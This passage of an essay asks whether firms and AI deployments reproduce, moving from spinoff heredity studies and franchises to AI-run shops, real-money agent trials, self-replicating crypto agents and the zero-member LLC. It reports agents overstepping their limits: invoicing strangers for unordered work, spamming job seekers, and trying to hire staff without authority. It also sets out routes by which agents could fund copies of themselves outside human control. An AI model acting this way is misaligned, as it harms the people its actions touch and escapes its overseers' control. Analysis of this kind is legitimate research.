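Klepper traced the origins of 714 firms that began making cars in the United States by 1925. Of these, 142 were employee start-ups, 224 had moved in from other industries or had founders who had run firms there, and 348 were other new firms. In any given year, employee start-ups were about 34% less likely to leave the industry than the other new firms. The nine that came from leading car makers and started large did best, with an exit rate 87% below that of otherwise similar firms. Part of their success probably came from starting large rather than from their parent companies.

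Successful car makers also had more offspring. Of the 96 firms that had any, 68 had only one, while the five with the most had all made leading cars. Olds Motor Works tied with Buick and General Motors for the most, although it was independent for only a few years. The best firms therefore had more offspring, and their offspring tended to do better than others. Both are among the conditions for natural selection.

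Klepper and Thompson (2005), in *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries*, report that 69 of the 465 laser makers with known origins were employee start-ups. These typically began with a type of laser that the founders' former employer, the parent firm, already produced. Klepper and Sleeper (2005), in *Entry by Spinoffs*, conclude that laser start-ups inherit knowledge from their parents that shapes them at birth.

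Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues (2004), in *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance*, came closest to measuring heritability. They studied makers of computer disk drives from 1977 to 1997, including 40 employee start-ups, and gave each firm two scores between 0 and 1. The technology score compared the storage density of the firm's drives with the best on the market. The pioneering score was the share of new drive sizes that the firm had introduced within a year of their first appearance.

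A parent's scores just before the founders left weakly predicted the start-up's scores over its lifetime, with a slope of 0.15 for technology and 0.11 for pioneering. If one parent's technology score was 0.2 higher than another's, its start-up's score would be 0.03 higher on average. The calculation also adjusted for sales, age and conditions in the industry, so these slopes are not strictly heritabilities.

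A simpler comparison gives a higher figure. About 33% of start-ups with pioneering parents were pioneers themselves, compared with 6.8% of those whose parents were not. The difference, 0.26, is the slope for this trait, while the slope for AI models' ability to handle images is 0.66. The start-up figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 40 start-ups.

All but four of the start-ups had better technology scores than their parents when they began, which copying alone would not produce. Founders often leave because they want to do something that their employer will not. Klepper and Thompson report that disagreements over products or management led to nine of the 13 employee start-ups that became leading car makers. In disk drives, Seagate and MiniScribe had developed a 3.5-inch drive but decided not to sell it, and frustrated employees left to found Conner Peripherals. Such an offspring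 is likely to differ from its parent in the respect that led to its founding.

Some disk-drive companies created subsidiaries to keep such employees. Agarwal and colleagues found that ventures backed by existing drive makers, including subsidiaries, had about the same technological advantage as employee start-ups. But the backed ventures were no better at pioneering than unconnected new firms and survived no longer. The group was small and included other kinds of venture, so this is weak evidence about subsidiaries.

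### What a law firm loses

Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, followed 513 Silicon Valley law partnerships from 1946 to 1996 to examine how parent firms and their offspring are affected when someone leaves one firm to found another. In 137 of the partnerships, at least one founder had worked at another local partnership, the parent, within the previous three years. During their first six years, these 137 firms failed at a rate about 38% lower than firms without a local parent.

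A parent's failure rate rose more than fourfold when one of its lawyers left to start a new firm, and then declined slowly. The risk was greater if the two firms did similar work. The failure rate was about 1.5 times as high if the new firm covered up to a quarter of the parent's areas of law, and about seven times as high if it covered more than half. Phillips adjusted for firm size and for departures in general, since a lawyer who retires also leaves a gap.

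To test whether lawyers were leaving firms that were about to fail, Phillips estimated each firm's risk of failure from features such as its size and age. Firms at higher risk were not significantly more likely to have offspring, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that possibility. Reproduction can harm parent organisms too. But a bird raising chicks uses its own resources, whereas lawyers who leave may take clients that the old firm wanted to keep.

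Offspring could also inherit weaknesses. If the parent had recently failed, the new firm's failure rate was about twice as high. Silicon Valley branches of San Francisco law firms failed about 1.5 times as often as new firms without a local parent, and Phillips suggests that the branches lacked local contacts and knowledge. A local lawyer's knowledge may be more useful than the name and money a branch receives from its parent.

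### Founders or firms?

All these patterns could also arise because able people tend to work at good firms. If they later start good firms of their own, parent and offspring will be alike even if the founders learned nothing from their employer. Similarly, an engineer who already knows one type of laser is likely to join a company that makes it and later to found another.

Zoologists can separate inheritance from upbringing by moving eggs between nests, but researchers who study firms cannot randomly assign future founders to employers. They rely instead on comparisons and statistical adjustments. Phillips, for example, adjusted for the founders' age but had no direct measure of their ability.

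Some of Phillips's results are hard to explain by founders' ability alone. Firms set up by name partners, the senior lawyers whose names a firm bears, resembled the founders' old firms more closely than those set up by junior lawyers did. The resemblance included the number of junior lawyers per partner, which is a feature of an organisation rather than a personal skill. Having worked at a large firm helped junior founders but not name partners. Phillips thinks name partners were more likely to bring habits that suited a large firm but not a small one. These results are the best evidence in these studies that ways of organising work pass from firm to firm, though name partners may simply have liked arrangements they had helped to design.

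Location complicates the evidence on car makers. Klepper found that firms near Detroit had offspring at about 2.8 times the rate of firms elsewhere, after adjusting for their success. Cabral, Wang and Xu (2011), in *The Determinants of Geographic Concentration of Industry*, conclude that local conditions and related industries did more than employee start-ups to concentrate car making in one area. *Scaling Production*, a more recent re-examination of Klepper's work, questions whether some important firms he counted as employee start-ups really were. It attributes Detroit's rise mainly to several firms that worked out how to make cars in quantity. Firms in one city may therefore resemble each other because they share suppliers and skilled workers, rather than because one is the offspring of another.

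### Routines as the inherited material

Routines are the usual candidate for what firms inherit, if they inherit anything. A routine is an organisation's repeated way of doing something, which outlasts the people who carry it out. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that routines play a part in economic change similar to that of genes in biology. Routines persist, differ between firms, and become more common when the firms that use them succeed.

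Taking an order in a restaurant is a simple example of a routine. The waiter writes a ticket, the cook reads it and starts the slowest dish first, and the waiter returns when a bell rings. Each person responds to what the others do, and nobody has to know the whole sequence. A new waiter learns the job by adjusting to what the others do, so after ten years the restaurant may have the same routine with an entirely different staff.

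Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen developed the comparison in *The Firm as an Interactor* (2004), treating routines as replicators and the firm as the interactor, because customers and competitors deal with the firm as a whole. They define a routine as a disposition to act in a certain way, rather than the behaviour itself. A restaurant still has its routine after everyone has gone home, just as a cell still has genes it is not using.

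This explains why employee start-ups are imperfect copies. A cook who leaves a restaurant knows the cook's part of the routine and has a rough idea of the waiter's. Several colleagues who leave together can reconstruct more of it, and Phillips found that law firms survived better if more of their founders came from local firms. Founders from different firms may have to reconcile different routines. Nineteen of the 137 offspring had more than one parent, and these seem to have failed more often than the rest, but there are too few of them to be very confident.

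A firm's knowledge is also easier to copy while the firm still exists. Hoetker and Agarwal (2007), in *Death Hurts, But It Isn't Fatal*, studied what happened to disk-drive makers' knowledge after the firms left the industry. They found that having a working firm as a template was critical to copying its knowledge. Patents and other written records remain after a firm closes, but other people can no longer watch how its engineers work.

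Routines can also spread without anyone founding a new firm, because managers change jobs and companies imitate their rivals. Bacteria similarly pass some genes directly to unrelated neighbours. So on Hodgson and Knudsen's account, routines could evolve even if no company ever had offspring. But imitation can be slow. One reader of an essay on corporate evolution observed that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, even after decades of effort by W. Edwards Deming and others.

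### Copying on purpose

A franchise chain makes copying its main business. A new McDonald's owner, for example, pays to equip the restaurant, trains in the company's methods, follows its manual and buys from approved suppliers. Inspectors check that the restaurant keeps to the standard.

In *Replication as Strategy* (2001), Winter and Gabriel Szulanski argue that copying a business is harder than it looks, because its managers rarely know exactly why it works. A company first has to find out, by running outlets and experimenting, which features are worth copying and can be copied. Winter and Szulanski call this information the "Arrow core", after the economist Kenneth Arrow. The company then reproduces those features in many places, using a working outlet as the template. If a new outlet has problems, its staff can compare it with the template, which contains useful details that aren't in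 any manual.

Intel applied the same idea to factories in a policy called "Copy Exactly!". Engineers perfect a process at one factory, and the others duplicate everything that might affect the result, even the length of pipes. Nobody may make an improvement at one site alone. If engineers show that a change is worthwhile, all the factories using the process adopt it. Intel had found that small, apparently harmless differences could reduce the share of working chips for months, and that it was often quicker to copy a detail than to find out whether it mattered.

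Some evidence suggests that franchises do better when they copy the original business closely. In 2006 Szulanski and Robert Jensen described how Mail Boxes Etc., a chain of postal and business-service shops, grew slowly in Israel while the local operator adapted the American model, then rapidly once the operator followed it closely. This was only one chain in one country. In *Reproducing Knowledge* (2012), Winter, Szulanski and two colleagues studied a large American franchise and found that outlets departing from the standard model were more likely to close. However, owners in trouble may have been more willing to experiment, so their difficulties could have caused some of the departures.

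### Yudkowsky's objection

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) accepts that companies compete, fail and occasionally have offspring, but argues that they copy themselves too inaccurately for selection to build up improvements. Much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who can't be duplicated for each new firm. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can build on only about four generations of success.

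DNA copying makes only about one error per hundred million letters in each generation, so a useful gene lasts long enough to spread and for a second gene that depends on it to evolve. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population, whereas companies have had perhaps ten generations in all.

He compares bankruptcy to the death of stars. Long-lived stars are easier to find because the others have burned out, but new stars do not copy them, so stars never accumulate features that help them last. Similarly, bankruptcy removes badly run companies, but this does not explain where good accounting systems come from. People design them, and selection adds only a little information about which designs work.

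The breeder's equation, which animal and plant breeders use to predict the result of selection, shows why copying matters:

response = heritability × selection difference

The selection difference is how far the chosen parents are above the average of their generation. The response is how far the next generation's average rises. Suppose the firms in an industry make an average of 100 chairs per worker each month, and those that have offspring average 110. The selection difference is 10. The next generation averages 101 chairs with a heritability of 0.1, and 109 with a heritability of 0.9.

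What happens later depends on why heritability is low. In livestock it is often low because much of the variation comes from food, weather and luck. The genes themselves still pass on accurately, so a breeder who selects equally strongly in every generation can add about the same gain each time. Yudkowsky's worry is about the copying itself. If new firms lose most of what made their parents special and drift back towards an ordinary firm's 100 chairs, they lose much of the earlier gain as well:

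new gain = heritability × (old gain + selection difference)

| Generation | Accurate copying, heritability 0.1 | Accurate copying, heritability 0.9 | Drift back to 100, heritability 0.1 | Drift back to 100, heritability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 109 | 101 | 109 |
| 2 | 102 | 118 | 101.1 | 117.1 |
| 5 | 105 | 145 | 101.1 | 136.9 |
| 10 | 110 | 190 | 101.1 | 158.6 |

With loose copying and a heritability of 0.1, progress practically stops after two generations, however long selection continues. At 0.26, roughly the figure for pioneering disk-drive makers, it would stop at about 103.5. This supports Yudkowsky if the low slope in the data on firms reflects poor copying.

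### How far the objection goes

In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), Michael Hannan and John Freeman, who worked in organisational ecology (the study of how populations of organisations change), argued that organisations survive partly because they are reliable, and that what makes them reliable also makes them hard to change. An industry may therefore change mainly because some firms fail and different ones enter. This requires firms to stay much the same while they last, but it does not require hundreds of generations.

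Phillips suggests that if offspring firms copy their parents and survive better than other new firms, the population of firms should become less diverse, much as inbreeding reduces genetic variety. His study did not test this prediction.

Selection among firms can transform an industry quickly. None of the first 69 American car makers was in the Detroit area, yet by 1910 seven of the ten largest were there, and those seven had 65% of the market. Even if employee start-ups explain only part of this, a few generations of firms were enough to matter. But it is easier to change which firms dominate an industry than to build a complicated new ability from many small inherited improvements, and Yudkowsky's objection is to the second.

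Some readers of his essay replied that he had measured the wrong thing. One pointed out that companies pass on documents and computer programs, which people can copy without error. Another cited the writer Eric Beinhocker, who treats the business plan, not the company, as the unit of selection. A third doubted that people copy plans accurately, because they understand the same idea differently. A company seems to have no single heritability, since its payroll software may pass to a new firm unchanged while its founder's judgement does not pass on at all.

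People can copy an organisation closely if they work at it, as franchises show. But selection needs differences between outlets, and a chain that enforces its standards removes most of them. Yudkowsky makes the same point about tiny self-copying machines, which could hardly evolve if every copy were nearly identical.

Most franchise outlets also have no offspring. A thousand restaurants may all follow one manual from headquarters, which makes them siblings. Occasionally an outlet contributes something new. Jim Delligatti, who ran McDonald's restaurants around Pittsburgh, introduced the Big Mac in 1967, and the company put it on menus across the country the following year. The burger spread because managers noticed that it sold well and told the other restaurants to make it, not because Delligatti's restaurants had more offspring than others.

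Yudkowsky's argument holds for companies that improve by selection alone, but managers in real companies can also recognise good ideas and spread them. Chains can therefore improve quickly without many generations.

### Are employees outside help?

The five kinds of help came from different people in each case:

| Kind of help | Agilent | Intel | A franchised restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | HP's routines | What the founders had learned at Fairchild and elsewhere | The chain's manual and training |
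| Builder | HP's managers and staff, with bankers and lawyers | The founders and their first recruits | The new owner, builders and the chain's trainers |
| Parts and energy | HP's staff and factories, and its usual suppliers | Investors' money, new recruits and purchased equipment | The owner's money, local staff and approved suppliers |
| Decision to copy | HP's board | The founders | The owner and the chain together |
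| Upkeep afterwards | Agilent's staff, suppliers and customers | Intel's staff, suppliers and customers | The restaurant's staff, with inspections and advertising by the chain |

People carried out every step. On one view, this does not count as help, because employees are parts of the company. *The UFAI among us*, a LessWrong post, describes corporations as a kind of artificial intelligence with humans as components. Without its staff, a company is little more than property and an entry in a register. Employees would then help a company to reproduce only in the sense that cells help an animal to reproduce.

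But employees are much more independent than cells. They have aims of their own, belong to other groups and can resign. An animal also grows its own cells from a fertilised egg, whereas a company recruits adults whom families and schools have raised. In this respect a company is like the bobtail squid, which has to collect its bacteria from the sea.

The most useful distinction is between what people do as part of their job and what they do for themselves. HP's managers were doing HP's work when they planned Agilent, and other managers in the same posts would have had the same task, so it is fair to say that HP divided itself, with some help from banks, lawyers and company registries. Noyce and Moore were not doing Fairchild's work when they founded Intel. Fairchild was a source of people and knowledge, but it did nothing to create Intel and had good reason to prevent it. In Webster and Malcolm's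 terms, it was a passive reproducer, like the page on the photocopier. A franchise is between the two, because the chain wants the new outlet and helps to set it up, but somebody outside the chain pays for it and runs it.

A company can therefore reproduce with little outside help and still depend entirely on people. HP contained the instructions, the builders and most of the parts for Agilent, but only because its tens of thousands of employees counted as part of the company. Counting employees this way makes their help internal, but the company needs just as much of it.

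## Could an AI inside a firm multiply by being sold or cloned?

Hewlett-Packard could divide in two because its employees did the work of dividing it. If software did most of a firm's work, the firm could copy that software instead of recruiting a second workforce.

A hypothetical tile wholesaler uses an AI system to answer customers, order stock, set prices and send invoices. The system consists of a language model, agent software and a folder with two years of notes about which suppliers deliver late and which builders pay late. A working installation like this is called a deployment. The vendor that developed the system has other customers, each with its own deployment.

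### Five routes to another deployment

| Route | What new thing exists | Who controls it | Can it give rise to more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor sells a copy of the software | A complete system on the buyer's computers | The buyer, within the terms of the licence | Yes in practice, though the licence may forbid it |
| The vendor sells access over the internet | An account with its own instructions and notes | The customer controls the instructions, and the vendor controls the model | Only if the vendor opens another account |
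| The wholesaler clones the system into a new branch | A second agent that starts with the first one's notes | The wholesaler | Yes, while the wholesaler keeps opening branches |
| A corporate spin-off takes the system along | A new company with the system inside it | The new company's board | Yes, without asking the old company |
| An agent earns money and pays for another agent | An agent with its own funds | Whoever can change its code or reach its money | Yes, if it earns more than it costs to run |

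A buyer of the software normally gets a copy without the wholesaler's notes. Both deployments come from the vendor's master copy, so they are more like siblings than parent and child.

Each new customer who buys access to a model adds a deployment, but may not add a running copy of the model. One copy can serve many customers at once, and the vendor starts extra copies when traffic is heavy and stops them when it is light.

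The cloned branch looks most like an offspring because it inherits what the first deployment has learned. But if both branches share one folder of notes and one inbox, the system has grown rather than reproduced, just as an aspen grows when it sends up another trunk.

A company can reproduce through a spin-off without its AI doing so. Suppose the wholesaler spins off its bathroom business and gives the new company its only installation of the AI. There are now two companies but still one installation. The AI multiplies only if both companies end up with a working copy.

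An AI agent that can pay for another agent doesn't need a buyer or a board in order to multiply. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, a post on LessWrong, describes a hypothetical programmer who gives a coding agent $50 and walks away. The agent takes freelance programming jobs and puts its earnings in a cryptocurrency wallet. If it used the money to start a second agent, the first agent would have made the decision to copy.

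### Did one deployment cause the next?

A factory can make a million kettles without any kettle having offspring. To tell reproduction from manufacture, ask whether the new deployment would exist if the old one had not. If the vendor would have made it anyway, it is one more kettle. The old deployment can make the difference in three ways:

- **Earnings:** its profits pay for another.
- **Persuasion:** a rival wholesaler sees how well it works and orders one.
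- **Decisions:** it decides to open a branch and sets up the system there.

A deployment often deserves only part of the credit for a later sale. If the rival had a 70% chance of buying the system without seeing it at work, the wholesaler's deployment deserves credit for only 30% of the sale. A vendor could estimate that share by arranging customer demonstrations in some regions but not others and comparing sales.

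Causing a deployment to exist is also different from causing it to have particular features. The rival's system exists because of the wholesaler's, but if the wholesaler had taught its own system a better way to chase late payments, the rival would not get it. A deployment can also influence another's features without causing it to exist, as when a vendor copies the wholesaler's instructions for a customer who had already signed. The rival's deployment still counts as an offspring under the loose definition of a reproducer. But a line of descent can pass on improvements only if each deployment influences the features of the next, as it does in the cloned branch.

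### How many successors are enough?

The number of successors that a deployment leaves is

successors = years in use × new deployments caused per year

A deployment that lasts two years and causes an average of 0.4 new ones a year leaves 0.8 successors, so each generation is smaller than the last. At 0.6 a year it leaves 1.2, and each generation is larger. Starting from 100 deployments, the tenth generation would have about 11 members in the first case and 619 in the second. How long a deployment lasts matters as much as its yearly rate, since one that causes 0.4 a year but lasts three years also leaves 1.2 successors.

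These figures are averages, and a single line can easily die out by chance. If each deployment lasts exactly two years and leads to new ones at random, at an average rate of 0.6 a year, about 69% of lines that start with one deployment eventually die out, even though lines grow on average.

A vendor's sales can grow even when its existing AI deployments don't generate enough new ones to replace those lost. Suppose the vendor has 50 deployments, gains 30 a year and loses 25. The total rises by five, and each deployment appears to bring in 0.6 more. But if the vendor's sales staff would have won ten of the new customers anyway, the existing deployments caused only 20 of the gains, or 0.4 each. Without the sales staff, the total would fall by five.

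### Patel's argument for copying whole firms

In the wholesaler's case the AI is one part of a firm. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, considers firms in which AIs do all the work, including management. Patel, who hosts a podcast about technology, assumes AI that can do basically anything a human can do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Firms grow slowly because they have to find and train people. A firm could copy a trained AI worker with its skills and judgement intact.
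2. The cost of training is shared among all the copies, so the firm can afford to give them much deeper expertise than any employee has.
3. The firm can copy whole teams that work well together, as well as individuals.
4. It can copy managers too. Copies of one chief executive could replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers and review every product.
5. The copies can report what they learn to a central model, which then passes it on to the others.
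6. A firm that succeeds can therefore serve as the template for new ones.

The last step is meant to solve a puzzle that Patel takes from the writer Gwern Branwen. If some corporations are much better than others, why are today's businesses not all descendants of one superb corporation from 50 years ago? Branwen answers that nobody can copy a corporation's people, which is close to Yudkowsky's objection. Patel expects automation to remove this obstacle.

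Patel gives only a 25% chance that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. Part of the essay also suggests that they would grow rather than reproduce. The economist Ronald Coase explained firms as a way to avoid the costs of arranging every piece of work on the open market. If AI makes it very cheap to organise work internally, a firm that needs another team can copy one and keep it. Patel doubts that a single firm would absorb the whole economy, because a firm's internal plans can drift from what customers want, and only profits and losses correct them.

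### What the copy would lack

Copying a firm does not copy its customers, so a thousand copies of the tile wholesaler would compete for the same builders and would not sell a thousand times as many tiles. Patel's firms could avoid this by sending each copy into a different market, but the original's success would then be weaker evidence that the copy will do well. One reader of the essay saw a wider problem, which is that businesses would lose the spending of the workers whom AI replaces.

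Capital is scarce too. Suppose a new branch needs £300,000 for stock and premises, and the AI system costs £5,000 to install. Making the system free would cut the starting cost by less than 2%. Patel's argument should apply first to firms that mainly sell advice or software, because skilled labour is most of their cost and the saving would be much larger.

Contracts belong to a particular company, so a landlord, an insurer or a tile manufacturer can refuse to give a new company the old one's terms. The new company also has no record of paying its bills. A branch of the same company avoids some of these problems, which is another reason to grow instead of reproducing.

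Local knowledge may not be useful elsewhere. Notes on which builders pay late in one town are no help in another, and in Silicon Valley the branches of San Francisco law firms failed more often than new local firms. But AI copies could learn a new town quickly and share what they found. Patel also expects private data to become more valuable once skills are easy to copy, because a rival could hire an equally good AI but not obtain the data the firm's own AI learned from. That gives a firm copying itself an advantage over anyone else who tries to copy it.

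These objections are consistent with the claim that firms could copy skills, but they make it unlikely that this would be enough to copy the firm.

### A shop that opened branches

An office shop run by Claude has already gained branches. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small fridge and some baskets of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesaler. Anthropic reports that the shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15.

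The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), went better. Newer models ran the shop with better tools, such as a record of what each item had cost, and the staff made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering requests. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, but it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and may have done more harm than good.

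During this phase, Anthropic expanded the shop to New York and London because, it says, employees there felt left out. The first shop therefore helped cause the others by making employees want one too, but it did not decide to open them or pay for them from its profits. People in each office stocked the new fridges. Anthropic also describes all three shops as the work of one Claudius, which makes the expansion look more like growth than reproduction.

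People kept control of spending and hiring. They gave Claudius no way to pay for anything itself, so that a human would check every purchase. When it tried to hire a staff member as a security officer at $10 an hour, a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the pay was below California's minimum wage. Anthropic concluded that the AIs still needed a lot of human support.

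### AI managers with human staff

Andon Labs later opened larger businesses. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an AI called Luna does the hiring, buying and pricing, while the staff greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit.

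*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of a policy it had written and forgotten. Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). Andon Labs also signed the three-year lease, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. By September the shop was losing money fast, according to a local news report cited in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

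A café in Stockholm shows a similar mixture of ability and waste. Andon Labs gave Mona, an AI that runs on Google's Gemini, a budget of about $21,000. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with bakeries and got permits for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. The café took $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 in roughly its first month, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). Some of that spending was on setup, so the figures do not prove that the café would keep losing money. Mona's success with permits and suppliers weakens the objection about local knowledge, at least for knowledge that an AI can get online or by asking.

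### Businesses with bank accounts

Since the first Vend shop, researchers have let AI systems spend money directly. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, a model received a small iPhone app business, a bank account and a virtual payment card. After 24 hours, its cash had fallen from $350 to $250.50, and the app had gained five users but no new revenue.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a larger trial. Seven leading models each got $300, a computer and a bank account, and were told to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing from customers. An agent running on Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for code reviews they had not ordered, and another running on Grok 4.5 sent job seekers so many emails that one complained publicly. The researchers stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices, which totalled $12,431.

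The agents spent about $360 on their businesses, but running the models cost around $2,800. That is about $130 a day for each agent, even though most chose to be idle much of the time. At that rate, an agent would have to earn $130 a day before it could save towards an offspring.

Andon Labs tested newer models in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which began on 30 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives these results:

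| Model | Sales in five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Astra came first mainly because it spent little. Claude found real customers for products such as same-day funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, but it spent more on advertising than it earned from sales. The losses exclude the cost of running the models. The rules reportedly allowed no human help, but Astra asked for it 21 times, and some tasks went to a person.

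Three days is a very short trial, and many businesses run by people would also lose money that early. The models do much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finished a simulated year of running a vending machine with an average of about $15,500. Andon Labs thinks AI systems are close to running profitable businesses alone, but these real-money trials have not yet produced the surplus an AI would need to pay for a successor.

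An AI-run business could also multiply by selling the means to copy it. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* offers a $39 guide with the prompts, memory files and safety checks that its AI operator uses, so that buyers can set up similar agents. Each agent set up this way would be an offspring of the first business, owing it both its existence and its instructions. On its second day the business had 24 visitors and no sales. It had also found a similar AI-run business that still reported no revenue after about 200 days.

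### Agents that pay for their offspring

An agent that wants to fund another without a bank can use cryptocurrency, because a wallet requires only a secret key and not a legal identity. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes an early attempt, a self-copying program that ran on a test version of the Ethereum network in 2022. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) sets out the basic condition for a real one: its expected revenue must cover its computing, storage and transaction fees. If it saves the rest for offspring, then

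offspring per year = 365 × (daily revenue − daily costs) / cost of starting one

An agent that earns $12 a day, costs $10 a day to run and needs $300 to start another can afford 2.4 offspring a year. A small change in income can change that number a lot. *Self-Sovereign Agent* considers having offspring share money with the original developer. If the developer took 10% of revenue, the agent would keep $10.80 a day and could afford only about one offspring a year.

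Spore.fun, a contest created by Marvin Tong of the blockchain project Phala Network, gives each AI agent its own cryptocurrency token. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent may have two offspring when its token reaches a "fully diluted valuation" of 500,000, and it dies if the valuation falls too low. This valuation is the token's price multiplied by all the tokens that could ever exist. A billion tokens at $0.0005 each would be worth $500,000 on this measure, even if the agent had almost no money and traders had bought only a few tokens. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) says the design lets agents operate with limited direct human intervention. But people with money at stake still influence reproduction, because traders can push the price over the threshold and token holders vote on the offspring's traits.

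**Automaton**, an open-source program from Conway Research, lets an agent start other agents and put money in their wallets, according to SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research*. An agent can also rewrite its own code. The project's description says "No human operator required" and "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." But a person has to install and set up the first agent, and the program's creator, Sigil Wen, reports buying more servers for the accompanying cloud service. TBPN Digest (2026) found Wen vague about which agents make money, supposedly because successful ones would not want to reveal their methods. That may be the reason, but there is no way to tell whether any agent has earned enough to pay for its offspring.

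**EternalSeedBox.** The best-documented of these projects doesn't use a language model to make decisions. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, designed a program that rents a server, shares freely licensed videos from it and keeps its money in Bitcoin. Every 12 hours it follows fixed rules:

1. If less than two days of paid time remain, it sends its money to the richest other server and waits to expire.
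2. If less than 30 days remain, it extends the lease.
3. If it could pay for another server and still have enough left for about 90 days, it rents one, installs the program and gives the new server 40% of its remaining Bitcoin.

The 90-day reserve depends on a number called caution, which the offspring inherits with a small random change. The program also moves the number a fifth of the way back towards 0.5, which gives caution a heritability of 0.8. For example, a parent with a caution of 0.6 has offspring that average 0.58.

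Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the program on a private copy of the Bitcoin system with a simulated server market. Given €10,000 and no income, the first server's line grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, and the last one expired on day 153. At €98 a month per server, the money could buy only about 102 months of server time across all the servers. With income, 268 servers were born and 190 died over 510 simulated days. Less cautious servers reproduced about 50% faster while money was coming in. They did not die faster when it stopped, although the designers had expected them to.

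The second test shows that the copying works, but not that it could pay for itself. No real user paid for anything, and the researchers set the income at ten times the rent because their test network lost about half the payments. The servers still received roughly five times what they needed. People also keep a great deal of control. Every server checks for new code once a minute and installs whatever the developers have published, so one person could change or stop the whole population.

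### Who owns the weights and who can sign

The law can stop an AI from multiplying even when the technology works and the money is available. A vendor that sells access protects the weights as a trade secret. Whether copyright also covers the weights is unsettled, because an automated process produces them. A firm that holds a copy under licence usually needs the vendor's consent to pass it to another company, so a spin-off that takes its AI along may need a new licence. Open-weight models remove much of this obstacle, since many of their licences let anyone copy and sell them.

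An AI system is not a legal person in any major legal system, so it can't own the weights, the money or the lease, and it can't be a party to a contract. The business behind Running Unattended needed a person to set up its accounts for this reason. An AI system can still make contracts for somebody else. Most US states have adopted a 1999 model law under which two computer programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed it, and the contract binds the people or companies that use the programs.

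Companies are also responsible for what their AI tells customers. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, much as the US Supreme Court had rejected Bowman's argument that the soybeans, not he, had made the copies.

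Putting the AI inside a company would solve the problem of signing, because a company is a legal person. But a company normally has people in charge. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be human. In *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of the future, the first companies without human workers still answer to human boards.

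### A company without members

The law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way around this in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). It uses the limited liability company, or LLC, an American form of business that has members instead of shareholders and does not need a board. The steps are:

1. A person founds an LLC and is its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the document that governs the company, which says that the LLC must do whatever a certain program decides.
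3. The founder transfers money or other property to the LLC.
4. The founder resigns, which leaves a company with no members and a program in control.

The program would still not be a legal person, but it could own property and make contracts through the LLC. The scheme might also allow a legal form of reproduction, because one LLC can be a member of another. A person would be needed only for the first company, which could then found a second, give it money and a copy of the program, and resign from it.

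The fourth step is the difficult one, because the model law that many states follow dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule. The lawyer Matthew Scherer argued in 2018 that this misreads the statutes and that courts should not accept a result that legislators never intended. Bayern has also suggested that two LLCs could own each other, so that each would have the other, rather than a human, as its member.

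Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted in 2018 that programs could control companies, but objected to the consequences. LoPucki argued that such companies would have the greatest advantage in crime, because there would be nobody to imprison. If one state or country changed its laws, they could move to another, and governments often do not know who controls the companies they register. These objections support changing the law, but they do not show that Bayern misread it.

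Even a valid company without members would need people to do business with it. Banks must identify the people behind an account, and a landlord or vendor can ask for a human guarantor. A company that used only cryptocurrency and open-weight models could avoid many of these checks, but it would still need to find customers and pay for its computers.

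## If buyers choose which AIs are copied, is that breeding or natural selection?

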